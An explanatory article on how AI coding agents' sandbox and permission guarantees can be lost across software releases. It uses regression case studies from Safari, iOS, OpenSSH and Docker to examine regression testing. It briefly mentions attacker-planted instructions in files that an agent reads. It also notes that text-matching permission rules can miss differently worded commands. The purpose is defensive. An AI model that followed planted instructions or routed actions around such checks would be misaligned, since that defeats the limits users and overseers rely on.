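# Keeping AI agents' isolation and permission guarantees intact across rapid software releases

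## What an agent's safety guarantees are and how a new version can lose them

An AI coding agent consists of a language model and a program called the agent tool. The model reads a request and proposes an action, such as running a shell command or editing a file. The agent tool decides whether to allow the action and, if so, carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next action. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are agent tools.

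Models make mistakes, and a web page or file that a model reads can contain instructions planted by an attacker, so vendors promise limits on what their agents can do. An isolation property states what the agent's code cannot reach, such as "no writes outside the project folder". A permission property states which actions need a person's approval or never run, such as "a denied command never runs". Teaching slides from UT Austin summarize the two properties as "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" Vendors update these tools every few days, and each update can change what the agent can touch or when it must ask.

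### Three kinds of limit

The operating system enforces some limits. The agent tool runs a command inside a sandbox, a restricted environment with a policy attached. To open a file, the command has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which blocks any request that the policy forbids, however the command is worded. Any program that the command starts falls under the same policy. According to *Sandboxing*, a page of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, Claude Code enforces its sandbox with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists the same two for Codex, plus seccomp, a Linux filter on the requests that a program can make to the kernel.

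Other limits are checks in the agent tool's own code. A Claude Code user can write rules that deny an action, require the tool to ask first, or allow it. The tool checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Anthropic says these rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". They still depend on the code recognising the action. A rule about shell commands compares text, so it can miss a differently worded command that starts the same program. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends the sandbox to users who need one.

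The weakest limits are instructions. A project can include a file named CLAUDE.md with instructions for how the model should behave in that project. According to Anthropic, these instructions shape what the model tries to do, not what the tool allows. A model may nearly always follow them, but nothing prevents it from violating them.

These limits fail for different reasons. An edit anywhere in the agent tool can break one of the tool's own checks. An operating-system limit can stop applying because the sandbox program changed, or because the tool no longer sends some action through the sandbox. If the vendor swaps the model, the new one may not follow an instruction that the old one did, even if the tool is unchanged.

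Users can also easily misjudge which limit covers which action. According to Anthropic in May 2026, the Claude Code sandbox applies to shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it, and only the permission rules govern them. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* tells staff and students that the most common mistake is to assume that the sandbox restricts everything. In a tool built this way, guaranteeing "no writes outside the project folder" requires the sandbox to block such writes by shell commands and the permission rules to block them by the built-in tools.

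### A guarantee belongs to one version

A guarantee that anyone can check is a claim that a property holds for a specific version, configuration and platform, as long as a specific set of assumptions is true. Changing any of these five parts makes it a new claim, which may be false.

The documentation of both tools has examples of each:

- **Version.** Claude Code asks before running certain process-listing commands that could print environment variables, which often hold passwords. Part of that check exists only from version 2.1.290.
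- **Configuration.** If the Claude Code sandbox cannot start, the tool by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Administrators can change a setting so that the tool stops instead.
- **Platform.** Codex supported the first version of Windows Subsystem for Linux, which runs Linux programs on Windows, through release 0.114. Release 0.115 moved the Linux sandbox to bubblewrap, and support ended.
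- **Assumptions.** Claude Code filters network traffic by the hostname that a program requests and does not inspect encrypted connections. The filter protects a user only if the approved domains deserve trust.

Careful evaluators write these conditions down. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) compared five sandbox products on a single Linux machine with a fixed kernel, fixed product versions and default settings. Their threat model was a single operator running untrusted code on infrastructure that the operator trusts. They write that readers who face a different threat need different evidence.

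Test results for version 1 are likewise evidence only about version 1. To extend the claim to version 2, the vendor has to test again or show that nothing in the update could affect the property. Showing this is easy for a corrected spelling mistake but hard for most updates, because an isolation property covers every piece of code that can write a file, including code written after the tests. Some of this code is not the vendor's, since an agent tool depends on an operating system, a model and often a separate sandbox program. *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation* (Yoo and Harman, 2010), a survey of research on retesting changed software, points out that a change in a third-party component can disturb the rest of a system whose developers cannot see inside that component.

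### An invented example

Suppose version 1 of an agent tool has only one function that writes files. Before writing, the function works out the target's full location and stops if it is outside the project folder. The vendor has three tests. One checks that a write inside the folder succeeds. The other two try to write to the user's home folder and to a system folder, and check that no file appears. All three pass, and since every write goes through that function, the vendor has good grounds to promise that the agent cannot write outside the project folder.

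Version 2 adds a feature that exports a session as a document. Its developer calls the operating system's file-writing routine directly and lets the model choose the location, so the agent can now write anywhere the user can. The old function hasn't changed, so the three tests run the same lines as before and pass again, and the test report is identical to the one for version 1.

The tests checked only one function, although the promise applied to the whole tool. This was enough in version 1 because no other code wrote files, but nobody had tested that assumption. A test that fails whenever code outside the approved function calls the file-writing routine would have caught the problem, as would one that tries a forbidden write through every feature. A sandbox around the entire tool would have blocked the export regardless of what the tests covered.

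Adding features causes such losses about as often as fixing bugs does, at least at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. *An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2022) found 187 public security flaws there that developers had traced to an earlier change. Bug fixes had introduced 78 of them and enhancements 77, while most of the rest came from maintenance tasks such as reorganising code. The discussions of the 72 bug fixes behind those 78 flaws mentioned the fix's security impact in only five cases.

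### Four kinds of failure

A guarantee can turn out to be false in four ways, which the table illustrates with the invented tool.

| Kind of failure | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | A later version lost a property that an earlier version had. | Version 1 confined all writes; version 2 does not. |
| Fix not carried forward | A repair in one version line is missing from later ones. | Version 2.4.1 confines the export; version 3.0, built from older code, does not. |
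| Incomplete fix | A repair closed the reported way of breaking the property and left another open. | Version 2.5 confines the export; an import feature still writes anywhere. |
| Original flaw | The property never held, from the day the feature shipped. | The check in version 1 never worked on Windows. |

Whether this is an original flaw or a regression depends on how the promise is worded. The export feature considered alone has an original flaw, because nobody ever confined it. But users received a promise about the whole tool, so it is more useful to call this a regression.

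The kinds also need different remedies. A test written alongside a fix will catch a later version that undoes the fix. If the vendor runs the test on every version line, it will also catch a line that never received the fix. It does little against an incomplete fix, because a test that repeats the reported attack passes as soon as the fix blocks that attack. Somebody has to look for other routes to the same result. Comparing versions will never reveal an original flaw, because every version behaves the same way.

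Faulty fixes are common enough to plan for. Braz and colleagues cite a study of four large operating systems in which at least 14.8 to 24.4 percent of fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect. Developers who had never touched the affected files before made 27 percent of the incorrect fixes. The study covered ordinary bugs, and the rate for security fixes may differ.

### Reading an affected range

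A CVE is a public identifier for one security flaw. It is meant to let different parties be confident that they are discussing the same flaw, according to the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0*. A CVE's record usually includes a range of affected versions, which normally ends at the version that fixed the flaw. The record can give separate ranges for separate platforms. Under the CVE Program's guide to these fields, a version is affected, unaffected or unknown, and a version missing from the record counts as unknown unless the record's author sets another default.

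The range of vulnerable versions can indicate the kind of failure. For OpenSSH, the standard software for logging in to remote machines, Qualys' *The regreSSHion Bug* lists versions before 4.4p1 as vulnerable, versions from 4.4p1 up to 8.5p1 as safe, and versions from 8.5p1 up to 9.8p1 as vulnerable again. This is a regression, because a later release lost a protection that an earlier one had added. The flaw has two CVE identifiers, from 2006 and 2024, so a reader with only one CVE record could miss the regression. Ullrich (2024), in *SSH "regreSSHion" Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in OpenSSH*, explains that the 2006 identifier applies because the old flaw came back.

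However, a gap in the range of affected versions does not prove a regression. In an example from the CVE Program's guide, versions from 2.0.0 are affected, 2.5.2 is repaired, 2.6.0 is affected again and 2.6.3 is repaired. Sorted by number, these versions show the same pattern as OpenSSH's, but nobody undid a repair. A single change introduced the flaw before 2.0.0, development then split into two branches, and each branch received its own repair. Only release dates can show why 2.6.0 was affected. If it came out after 2.5.2, the vendor did not carry the fix forward. If it came out earlier, the vendor repaired the two branches one after the other.

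An incomplete fix tends to lead to a second CVE, whose range of affected versions extends past the release that was supposed to fix the flaw. The most familiar range, "all versions before X", is the hardest to interpret. In a CVE record, a range that starts at "0" has no lower bound. The Go programming language project also handles records in a related format called OSV, and a comment in its code reserves "0" for flaws that have existed from the "beginning of time". Read that way, the range means that every earlier version had the flaw, but the author of the record often knew only which version contained the fix.

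*Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading such records can be. It compared entries in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of CVEs, with the code change that introduced each flaw. In the main dataset, 85 percent of the records put the start of the affected range too early, in the worst case by 9,765 days, or almost 27 years. The comparison left out flaws whose origin the researchers' software failed to find, so the share may not carry over to the whole catalogue. The researchers reported 16 wrong records, and the database corrected all of them. In their view, analysts who know only the fixed version are probably being cautious when they mark every earlier version as affected. Someone auditing an agent tool therefore can't tell from "all versions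 before 2.1" whether the flaw was there from the start or was a regression introduced the week before.

Finding the version where a flaw first appeared takes work. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification*, had two experienced programmers trace the origin of 1,128 flaws in well-known open-source projects. Each flaw took about half an hour of labour, and the programmers at first disagreed on 134. The researchers then ran 12 automated tools on the same flaws, and none found the exact set of affected versions in more than 45 percent of cases. Combinations of tools stayed below 60 percent. Qi and colleagues have since reported scores of about 94 percent for their own method on two tidily managed projects, but they scored each version separately, which is a more lenient test than requiring the exact set. These methods need the source code's history, so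 outsiders cannot use them on a product whose vendor keeps that history private.

A machine can also be safe even though its version number falls inside the affected range. Ullrich reminds administrators that many Linux distributions patch old versions without changing the number.

### What a regression test can establish

A regression test is an automatic check that is rerun on later versions to confirm that a behaviour or repair is still in place. *A systematic classification of security regression testing approaches* (Felderer and Fourneret, 2015) defines security regression testing as a combination of regression and security testing meant to ensure that changes do not harm a system's security.

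A failed test is strong evidence that the tool broke a guarantee on that build and platform, with that input. A pass is much weaker evidence that the guarantee holds, because it covers only one input. No number of passes can prove a guarantee such as "no writes outside the project folder", though a well-chosen set of tests can make it reasonable to think the guarantee probably holds.

Each test also needs an oracle, which is a source for the correct result. For an isolation property, the guarantee itself can be the oracle. The test attempts a forbidden write, then checks whether a file appeared on the disk. Using the previous version as the oracle takes less work. The vendor records what version 1 did and requires version 2 to do the same. This catches regressions, but it treats any flaw already in version 1 as correct behavior. Differential testing, which feeds the same inputs to two implementations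 and reports any difference, similarly misses mistakes that both share.

A test can also pass for the wrong reason. If the target folder does not exist, the forbidden write fails whether or not the sandbox is running. To rule this out, the same write must succeed with the sandbox switched off. Without that control, the result is inconclusive, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison has a strict rule that inconclusive results count as neither passes nor failures.

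Tests can also become outdated. If the vendor decides in version 3 that the agent may write to a temporary folder, a test that expects the write to be refused will fail, and someone has to judge whether the test is out of date or the guarantee is broken. Yoo and Harman call a test obsolete when the specification it checks has changed. The judgement can be wrong. According to Ullrich, old flaws return because developers never added a test for the repair, or because they left no comment to explain a test and a colleague later removed it as unnecessary.

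Users reported 30 of the Mozilla flaws that Braz and colleagues examined, and crashes during use revealed another 15. Tools that watch a running program for errors, mostly memory errors, found 24, and failed internal checks in the code revealed 10. These figures don't measure how well Mozilla's tests work, because a regression that a test stops before release never becomes a public security report. But much of the detection in these cases relied on a visible failure. An agent tool that writes a file in the wrong place does not crash, because every instruction runs correctly, so only a test that checks the guarantee itself can detect the error.

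One of the Mozilla developers whom Braz and colleagues interviewed said that adding a test for a security fix in an open project would "paint a target on the change", because the test is public before users have the update. Developers therefore have a reason to leave out the test that would protect the fix later.

### Choosing tests when time is short

The simplest policy is to run every test on every change, which Yoo and Harman call retest-all. Braz and colleagues, citing Felderer and Fourneret, report that it is also the most common approach to finding security regressions, though it is limited in detecting and locating faults. Test suites grow with the software, and eventually a full run takes longer than the time between releases. Yoo, Nilsson and Harman, in *Faster Fault Finding at Google Using Multi Objective Regression Test Optimisation*, described this problem at Google, where products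 came from one continually changing codebase. Yoo and Harman's survey covers three ways to save testing time, each of which can unintentionally drop a security test.

Test selection picks the tests relevant to a change, usually by analysing which tests run the modified code. In the invented example, this method would skip all three old tests because none of them runs any new code, and it would find no other tests to run. The survey notes that most research on selection assumes that the specification stays the same and leaves writing new tests to a different field. That assumption does not hold for a tool that gains features with every update.

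Test minimisation removes redundant tests. The vendor lists requirements, notes which tests satisfy each one, and looks for the smallest set of tests that covers the whole list. Finding this set is computationally hard (NP-complete), so engineers use approximations. The choice of requirements matters more than the algorithm. For example, if the only requirement is to run every line of the path check, the home-folder test and the system-folder test both satisfy it, so minimisation removes one. Both tests stay if the list names each folder as a place the agent must never write to.

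Test prioritisation keeps every test but first runs the ones most likely to find a fault. Testing can stop at any point, for example when the release is due, and any remaining tests will not have run on that version. If those include the write-confinement tests, the vendor is promising write confinement based on results from an older version.

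## Safari, iOS and OpenSSH: repairs undone by later versions

A vendor that relies on test results from an older version assumes that nobody has since undone what those tests confirmed. That assumption was wrong for three serious flaws, two at Apple and one at the OpenSSH project. Developers had fixed each flaw, but a later version reintroduced it, and no failing regression test alerted them.

| Software | First repair | Repair lost | Second repair | How the loss came to light |
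|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safari | February 2013 | December 2016 | January 2022 | Attackers were using the flaw |
| iOS | May 2019 (12.3) | July 2019 (12.4) | August 2019 (12.4.1) | An old tool for unlocking iPhones worked again |
| OpenSSH | 2006 (4.4p1) | October 2020 (8.5p1) | July 2024 (9.8p1) | Researchers at Qualys found it |

### The rule that WebKit lost

WebKit, the part of Safari that displays web pages, has to run the code in those pages without letting it take over the device. CVE-2022-22620 was a flaw that broke this isolation. According to the official description in INCIBE's *CVE-2022-22620* (2022), a record kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, a malicious page could make the browser run an attacker's code, and Apple had a report that attackers might already be doing so. Stone (2022), a researcher at Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, found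 from WebKit's code history that its developers had fixed the same flaw nine years earlier.

The flaw was a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory after it has been freed. WebKit stores the state of each page in the browsing history, and several parts of the program share that stored state. WebKit counts the references to it and frees the memory when the count reaches zero. A function that takes a counted reference adds one to the count and subtracts one when it finishes. A function can instead take a raw pointer, which is just the memory's address and doesn't change the count. This is safe only if another part of the program is certain to hold a counted reference the whole time. Otherwise WebKit may free the memory while the function is still using it, and the function then reads whatever the program has since put there. Attackers who can choose the new contents can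 often take control of the program.

In February 2013, WebKit's developers made the functions that used the stored state take counted references. The researcher Sergei Glazunov had reported one route to the flaw, and the developers also closed others, including the one that later became CVE-2022-22620.

Two large clean-ups undid this work. In October 2016 a developer made a commit to replace one way of reporting errors with another. The same commit also changed the function that hands out the stored state, so that it returned a raw pointer. Stone struggled to find a reason for this change and suspects that the developer was tidying up in passing. The flaw did not come back yet, because the receiving function still took a counted reference. In the December clean-up, that function's callers appeared to pass it either an empty value or a raw pointer, so the counted reference looked unnecessary.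 The developer noted in the change log that "No one was passing ownership" and removed the counted reference.

The October commit changed 40 files, adding 900 lines and deleting 1,225. The December commit changed 95 files, adding 1,336 lines and deleting 1,325. Stone thinks developers and reviewers can't reasonably be expected to understand the security implications of every change in commits that large, especially changes to how long memory stays in use.

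The flaw was back for about five years, and nobody knows for how much of that time attackers exploited it. The second repair, which Stone dates to January 2022, mainly gave the receiving function a counted reference again. Apple's updates followed in February, according to Security Affairs' *Google expert detailed a 5-Year-Old flaw in Apple Safari*.

The public record omits most of this history. INCIBE lists every Safari version before 15.3 as vulnerable, although the code contained the fix from February 2013 to December 2016. The 2013 flaw never received its own CVE, so there was no earlier record to compare with this one.

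### A test that could no longer fail

In 2013, the developers added a regression test that crashed vulnerable versions of WebKit. Stone ran it on the version that contained the 2022 flaw, expecting a crash that would make the rest of the analysis easy, but the test passed.

The test passed because it tried only the route that Glazunov had reported, while the flaw was now reachable by a different one. Along with the repair, the developers had also added separate hardening that prevented a page's code from running at the moment the test depended on. From then on, the test checked the hardening, which still worked in 2022, and would pass whether or not the functions held counted references.

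When developers write a regression test, they can check that it detects the loss of the repair by removing only the repair and confirming that the test fails. This is the same kind of control as switching off a sandbox to confirm that a forbidden write would otherwise succeed. In 2013, this check would probably have shown that the test could no longer detect the loss of the counted references. Repeating it for each function the repair had changed would also have shown which functions had no test.

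Agent tools are prone to the same mistake because they often have two defences against one action. Suppose a permission rule and a sandbox both block a shell command from writing to the user's home folder. A test that tries the write and looks for the file will pass as long as either defence works. If an update breaks the permission rule, the test still passes because of the sandbox, but users who run the tool without the sandbox are no longer protected. To catch this, the vendor has to test each defence with the other switched off.

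Measuring which code the tests run would not have helped WebKit much either. Stone found that five of the 80 existing tests for browsing history already ran the function that contained the flaw, so a coverage report would have counted the function as tested. But these were tests of ordinary navigation, and a use-after-free has no effect unless something frees the memory while the function is still running. Tests can run every line of such a function without causing that to happen.

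### What the 2013 developers did right

Stone does not blame the original developers and sees "no easy answer" to what anyone should have done differently. The developers had closed every route to the flaw, including unreported ones. They had also submitted a test, explained the flaw and its repair in detailed commit messages, and added the hardening as a further defence.

The developers repaired several routes but tested only one. A test for each route would have had a better chance of catching the December commit, but writing them would have taken a lot of work. Each test requires somebody to work out how to trigger the flaw by that route, and in 2022 Stone needed Glazunov's help to do this for a single one. After repairing a route, a team has little reason to spend days proving that the flaw could be triggered through it.

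Stone puts more weight on working conditions. Development teams inherit old code, face pressure to review changes quickly and get little reward for security work or careful refactoring. They also lack protections against memory errors. Stone recommends giving developers and security teams time to review patches and rewarding them for doing so. She argues that this would save money in the long run. Apple had to analyse the same flaw and then write, test and release a fix twice, the second time while attackers were using the flaw.

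### How many attacks relied on old flaws

The Safari flaw was one of 18 zero-days (flaws that attackers used before a fix was available) that Project Zero counted between January and 15 June 2022. Stone (2022) classed at least nine of the 18 as variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, including four variants of zero-days from 2021. Stone concluded that more comprehensive patching and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the 18.

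Most of that half depends on better patching rather than regression tests. Stone lists only two of the nine as regressions, the Safari flaw and the Windows flaw PetitPotam. Many of the others came from incomplete fixes, which a test of the reported attack does not catch, and Safari already had a regression test. The count is good evidence that vendors should look for the underlying cause, but weaker evidence that rerunning old tests would have stopped many attacks.

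The figures for the whole of 2022 are similar. In Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023), 17 of 41 zero-days (41 percent) were variants of publicly known flaws, compared with 25 percent in 2020. The same two were still the only ones marked as regressed patches. Google does not attribute the increase only to worse patching, because defenders may also have become better at recognising variants. It calls a patch complete only if it is both correct, meaning the flaw can no longer be exploited, and comprehensive, meaning the fix is applied everywhere it is needed. The 2013 WebKit repair met both conditions, but later edits still undid it.

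Google's more recent reports do not show whether the share of variants has changed. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Browsers accounted for less than 10 percent of the 2025 total, and memory errors such as use-after-free for about 35 percent. The report sorts the flaws by product, type and attacker, but gives no figure for variants or lost repairs. All these counts leave out attacks that nobody detected and lost repairs that no attacker found.

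### iOS 12.4: a repair lost within ten weeks

On 13 May 2019, Apple (2019) released iOS 12.3 with a fix for CVE-2019-8605, a use-after-free in the kernel that Ned Williamson had found while working with Project Zero. A malicious app could use it to run code with system privileges, which defeats the isolation between apps and the rest of the phone. SC Magazine reported that iOS 12.4, released on 22 July, undid the fix, so updating from 12.3 to 12.4 made a phone vulnerable again.

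A hobbyist seems to have noticed first. According to MacRumors' *Apple Accidentally Unpatches Vulnerability, Leading to New iOS 12.4 Jailbreak* (2019), a user tried an old jailbreak, a program that removes Apple's limits on what an iPhone can run, and found that it worked on iOS 12.4. The user had in effect run a regression test. By 18 August a new public jailbreak was available, and Threatpost (2019) quoted its author telling people still on 12.3 to upgrade to 12.4 if they wanted to use it.

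Apple restored the repair in iOS 12.4.1 on 26 August, 35 days after iOS 12.4 removed it. *About the security content of iOS 12.4.1* (2019) has the same CVE number and one-sentence description as the May advisory. In it, Apple thanks the jailbreak's author for assistance but does not mention that 12.4 had undone an earlier repair.

It also gives no cause, and Apple had not answered Threatpost's questions when the story appeared. SecurityWeek's *Apple Patches Re-Introduced Jailbreak Vulnerability* attributes the loss to a code change in 12.4. Apple may instead have built 12.4 from a copy of the code that predated the repair and failed to carry the fix forward, as happened with a fix in Docker. Outsiders cannot tell which occurred. A reviewer at Apple could spot a harmful change, but would have no change to spot if the repair had never been in that copy. Running the old test on the finished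 version detects the loss in both cases.

Azad (2020), also at Project Zero, described another Apple regression. Two parts of the iOS kernel could each free the same piece of memory if their timing coincided. Apple repaired this in iOS 12 by not freeing the memory in the risky cases, but then sometimes nothing freed it, and the phone slowly lost memory. In iOS 13 Apple fixed that leak by resuming the freeing of the memory, and the original flaw returned. Neither change dealt with the cause, which was that the code never made clear which part was responsible for freeing the memory. Azad wrote that anyone who remembered the original flaw could have recognised its return by comparing the published source code of the two versions.

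Azad inferred from these two cases that Apple was not running effective regression tests on old security flaws, even widely publicized ones. Apple may have had tests that still passed when the flaws returned, as WebKit's did.

### OpenSSH: two lines lost in a merge

OpenSSH's developers write it for the OpenBSD operating system, then merge their changes into a portable edition for Linux and other systems. The portable edition has extra code to handle differences between those systems, and one of its safeguards depended on two lines of that code.

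The safeguard concerned signal handlers, the functions a program runs when the operating system interrupts it with a signal. If the signal arrives while the program is reorganising its memory, and the handler starts to do the same, the program can corrupt its own data. A handler should therefore call only functions that are safe to run at any moment. On some systems, writing to the system log is not safe. In 2006 Mark Dowd found that OpenSSH's signal handling broke this rule, and the flaw became CVE-2006-5051. The portable edition later had a condition around one logging step, so that on systems where logging was unsafe the program exited without writing the log entry.

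The condition disappeared in October 2020, when the project reworked its logging code. Miller (2025), an OpenSSH developer, took the blame in *Inquiry about regreSSHion postmortem* for losing the two lines, which existed only in the portable edition, while merging a change of about 500 lines by hand. Reviewers read nearly every non-trivial change to OpenSSH before it goes in, but nobody reviews it again after the merge. Miller (2024), in *Announce*, offered users who did not want to upgrade a minimal repair that puts the two lines back.

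OpenSSH (2024) rated the new flaw, CVE-2024-6387, critical because an attacker might be able to run code with full administrator rights. It affected only the portable edition, not OpenBSD. Qualys warned that more than 14 million potentially vulnerable servers were exposed to the internet, according to TechTarget's *Critical OpenSSH vulnerability could affect millions of servers*. As with iOS, people on older software were safer. Debian's *CVE-2024-6387* lists the Debian release with OpenSSH 8.4p1 as unaffected because the vulnerable code was introduced later, while the next release, with 9.2p1, needed a patch. The record also lists the commits that introduced and fixed the flaw, which makes it far more useful to an auditor than the Safari record.

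Miller wrote that the project could do better with more resources. After the flaw came to light, the developers concentrated on limiting the damage from future mistakes. OpenSSH 9.8 splits the server into a small program that accepts connections and a separate one that handles each session, and it temporarily blocks addresses that behave suspiciously. These changes make this type of flaw harder to exploit but do not detect lost lines. OpenSSH labels each merged commit with the OpenBSD commit it came from, and Miller invited critics to compare the two. A simple script might catch lost lines by making that comparison for every merge and flagging any deleted line that existed only in the portable edition. A reviewer would then have had a handful of lines to check instead of 500.

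Old CVE records are also a poor basis for writing tests. Solar Designer (2024), a security researcher, pointed out on a public mailing list that the description of CVE-2006-5051 had been wrong since 2006. It says that attackers could run code only if the server used GSSAPI, an optional login method, but an engineer who examined the flaw in September 2006 concluded that the GSSAPI code was harmless. The error misled people discussing the new flaw at least twice. A regression test based on that description would have used the wrong configuration.

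OpenSSH 9.8 also repaired a less serious loss of protection. Version 9.5 had introduced decoy network packets to hide the timing of a user's keystrokes from eavesdroppers. The feature had never worked, because a logic error sent the packets in a pattern that let eavesdroppers tell real ones from decoys. The same error disabled a much older protection used when a user types a password. Testing the new feature alone could have revealed its own flaw but not this regression.

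### Why timing flaws escape ordinary tests

The keystroke error was deterministic, so a test that recorded the traffic from a typical session could have caught it. The signal flaw is harder to catch by testing because it has an effect only if a signal arrives at a particularly bad moment, so the faulty program usually behaves exactly like the repaired one.

OpenSSH reported that an attack in the laboratory took six to eight hours of continuous attempts on average. If the chance of success stays constant, a test that runs for time *t* has a probability of 1 − e^(−t/T) of detecting a flaw that takes an average time *T* to appear. With *T* at seven hours, a ten-minute test would catch the flaw about 2 percent of the time, and a 95 percent chance would require about 21 hours. These figures are for a complete attack, and a test might need less time because it only has to detect the first sign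 of damaged memory.

A 21-hour test is far too slow to run on every change, but a vendor could still require a pass before each release, even for a browser such as Chrome with two-week releases or an agent tool that ships every few days. The vendor would have to start the test early enough and accept that a pass leaves some doubt.

Azad's work on the iOS 13 flaw shows that a test can miss a flaw if it stops too soon. The researchers who discovered the original flaw had published a program that demonstrated it. Azad ran this program on the newer system for about a minute, saw nothing and began to suspect a different flaw. The same program later turned out to crash the system if left running for long enough. Azad argues that simple regression tests would have caught this easily. That is true if the tests run long enough, but an automatic test that stopped after a minute could have reported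 a pass.

Developers can also remove chance from the test by making a special build of the program pause at the dangerous point and delivering the signal there. The test then produces the same result every time, but it covers only the points that somebody thought to include.

### Checking the rule instead of waiting for the failure

Another approach is static analysis, which checks code without running it. In OpenSSH, signal handlers were not supposed to call unsafe functions, and a tool can look for such calls even if they rarely cause harm.

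On the day of the OpenSSH announcement, a reader of LWN (2024), a Linux news site, suggested that static analysis should be able to catch the mistake. Another objected that a call from a signal handler is dangerous only if the signal has interrupted something unsafe. Some programs block signals except at chosen moments, and a tool that didn't account for this would raise false alarms. That is a good objection to a tool meant for all programs, but it matters less for a single project, which can adopt the stricter rule for its own code and accept a few unnecessary warnings.

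OpenSSH could have used an even narrower check. The safeguard required one function to skip logging on certain systems, so an automatic check could build the program for such a system and confirm that the compiled function contains no call to the logging code. The check would take seconds, give the same result every time it ran on the same code, and fail on the October 2020 commit.

Comments would probably have helped less. The condition that Miller lost tested a setting named for the need to log safely in a signal handler, so the explanation disappeared with the code. Comments do help people who are deliberately editing a function. A commenter on LWN complained that it wasn't obvious from the OpenSSH function that a signal handler would call it, partly because the call went through a macro, a shorthand that the compiler expands. The commenter proposed that signal handlers should not call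 any of the project's own functions, which would make the rule visible in the handler itself.

The 2013 WebKit commit messages described the flaw well, but a developer tidying up the code three years later would have had to search the history to find them. A comment beside the counted reference would have been visible when the developer decided that nobody was passing ownership. A static check that rejected raw pointers to the stored page state could have stopped the December commit, and perhaps the October one, without anyone having to know how to reach the flaw. The check would have needed a comment too, because a developer who thought the counted reference was pointless might well have thought the same of the check.

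## Docker and runc: repairs that were lost or incomplete

Docker lost a repair because it fixed one version of its software and did not carry the fix over to later versions, whereas in WebKit and OpenSSH developers removed a repair while editing the code around it. Docker noticed more than five years after the original repair and put the fix back, but another way to break the same property stayed open for 20 more months.

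Docker runs programs in containers. A container is a group of processes with their own view of the file system, the network and the other running processes, although they share the host machine's kernel. Its isolation depends on that kernel and on the programs that set up the container. One of these is the Docker daemon, a background service that receives requests such as "create a container from this image". The daemon starts the container with runc, a low-level tool that Kubernetes and other platforms also use, according to SecurityWeek.

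### What an authorization plugin has to see

By default, anyone who can send requests to the daemon can run every Docker command, a model that Docker calls "all-or-nothing". The daemon usually has administrator rights, so that person can in effect take over the host. Organisations that want finer control can install an authorization plugin, a separate program that approves or denies requests. According to Docker's *Access authorization plugin*, the daemon passes each request to the installed plugins in order and grants access only if all of them approve.

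The plugin receives the user's identity, the request's headers and its body. In a request to create a container, the body specifies which host folders the container can use and which privileges it gets. Without the body, the plugin can identify that a user wants to create a container, but can't check whether the container is harmless.

The plugin must receive the whole request that the daemon will carry out. Agent tools need an equivalent guarantee, because a rule against certain commands gives no protection if the text checked against it differs from the text the shell runs.

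Docker's daemon deliberately withholds the body of login requests from the plugin, presumably because it contains a password. It also withholds any body that is not in JSON, the text format that Docker's commands use. The daemon needs code to recognise each of these cases, and a mistake in that code can make it withhold a body that the plugin needs.

### A repair that missed the next version

Docker says the flaw, CVE-2024-41110, was discovered in 2018. A specially crafted request could reach an authorization plugin without its body, so the plugin might approve a request it would otherwise have refused. Docker fixed this in version 18.09.1 in January 2019, but version 19.03 and later versions lacked the fix. Docker noticed the omission in April 2024 and released patches on 23 July.

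An earlier copy of the GitHub Advisory Database record gives the flaw a severity of 10.0, the maximum. The later version, *Authz zero length regression* (2024), gives it 9.9, as does Red Hat's *CVE-2024-41110*. These scores mostly reflect how much damage a successful attack would do. Docker still considered exploitation unlikely, and the flaw affected only users who relied on plugins.

The paid edition of the same software kept the repair. NVD's *CVE-2024-41110 Detail* lists Docker EE 19.03 as not vulnerable, along with every version of its successor, Mirantis Container Runtime. Docker has not explained why the free edition differed. Confidentiality may have played a part. Adding a fix to the public main code can reveal an undisclosed flaw, so a vendor may repair the release branch first and then have to remember to copy the fix to the main code. A script could check for fixes that were never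 copied. The public copy of Docker's 2018 repair has a line that identifies the commit it came from. Before each major release, the script could collect such lines from the older branches and report any commit with no counterpart in the new one.

Hyde's commit, *Authz plugin security fixes for 0-length content and path validation*, contained both the repair and eight new test cases. Docker lost both in version 19.03, so that version's test run could not detect the missing repair. Tests for security repairs are safer in a separate suite that runs against each finished release.

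The eight test cases were also a poor match for the reported flaw. Hyde's commit changed how the daemon uses a request's stated length when deciding whether to forward the body, and it tightened the rule for recognising login requests. All eight cases test the login rule. They call a function that receives only the request's address and headers, and a different function handles the length decision. They would still have passed if a later edit had undone only the length repair. Some would have failed if carried forward to 19.03, revealing the loss, but only because that version lacked the login change as well as the length repair.

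A user could see the property fail without mounting an attack. *Docker API request body is not passed to the authorization plugin*, an undated post on Docker's forum, describes a plugin that received the body when requests came from Docker's own client but not when they came from a Java library, although both clients declared the same content type. The user had in effect done a differential test, but treated the result as a puzzling inconsistency. A project that writes down its security properties is more likely to recognise such a report as a security problem.

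### The same property fails again

On 25 March 2026, Docker released version 29.3.1 with a repair for CVE-2026-34040. The flaw is in Moby, the open-source project behind Docker Engine. Moby's maintainers describe the flaw as "an incomplete fix for CVE-2024-41110" in the GitHub Advisory Database entry *Moby has AuthZ plugin bypass when provided oversized request bodies* (2026).

The two advisories describe almost the same failure. In both, the daemon forwards a specially crafted request to the plugin without its body, and the plugin may then allow a request it would otherwise have denied. The causes differ. In 2026 the daemon withheld the body because the request exceeded a fixed size limit, but it still carried out the full request.

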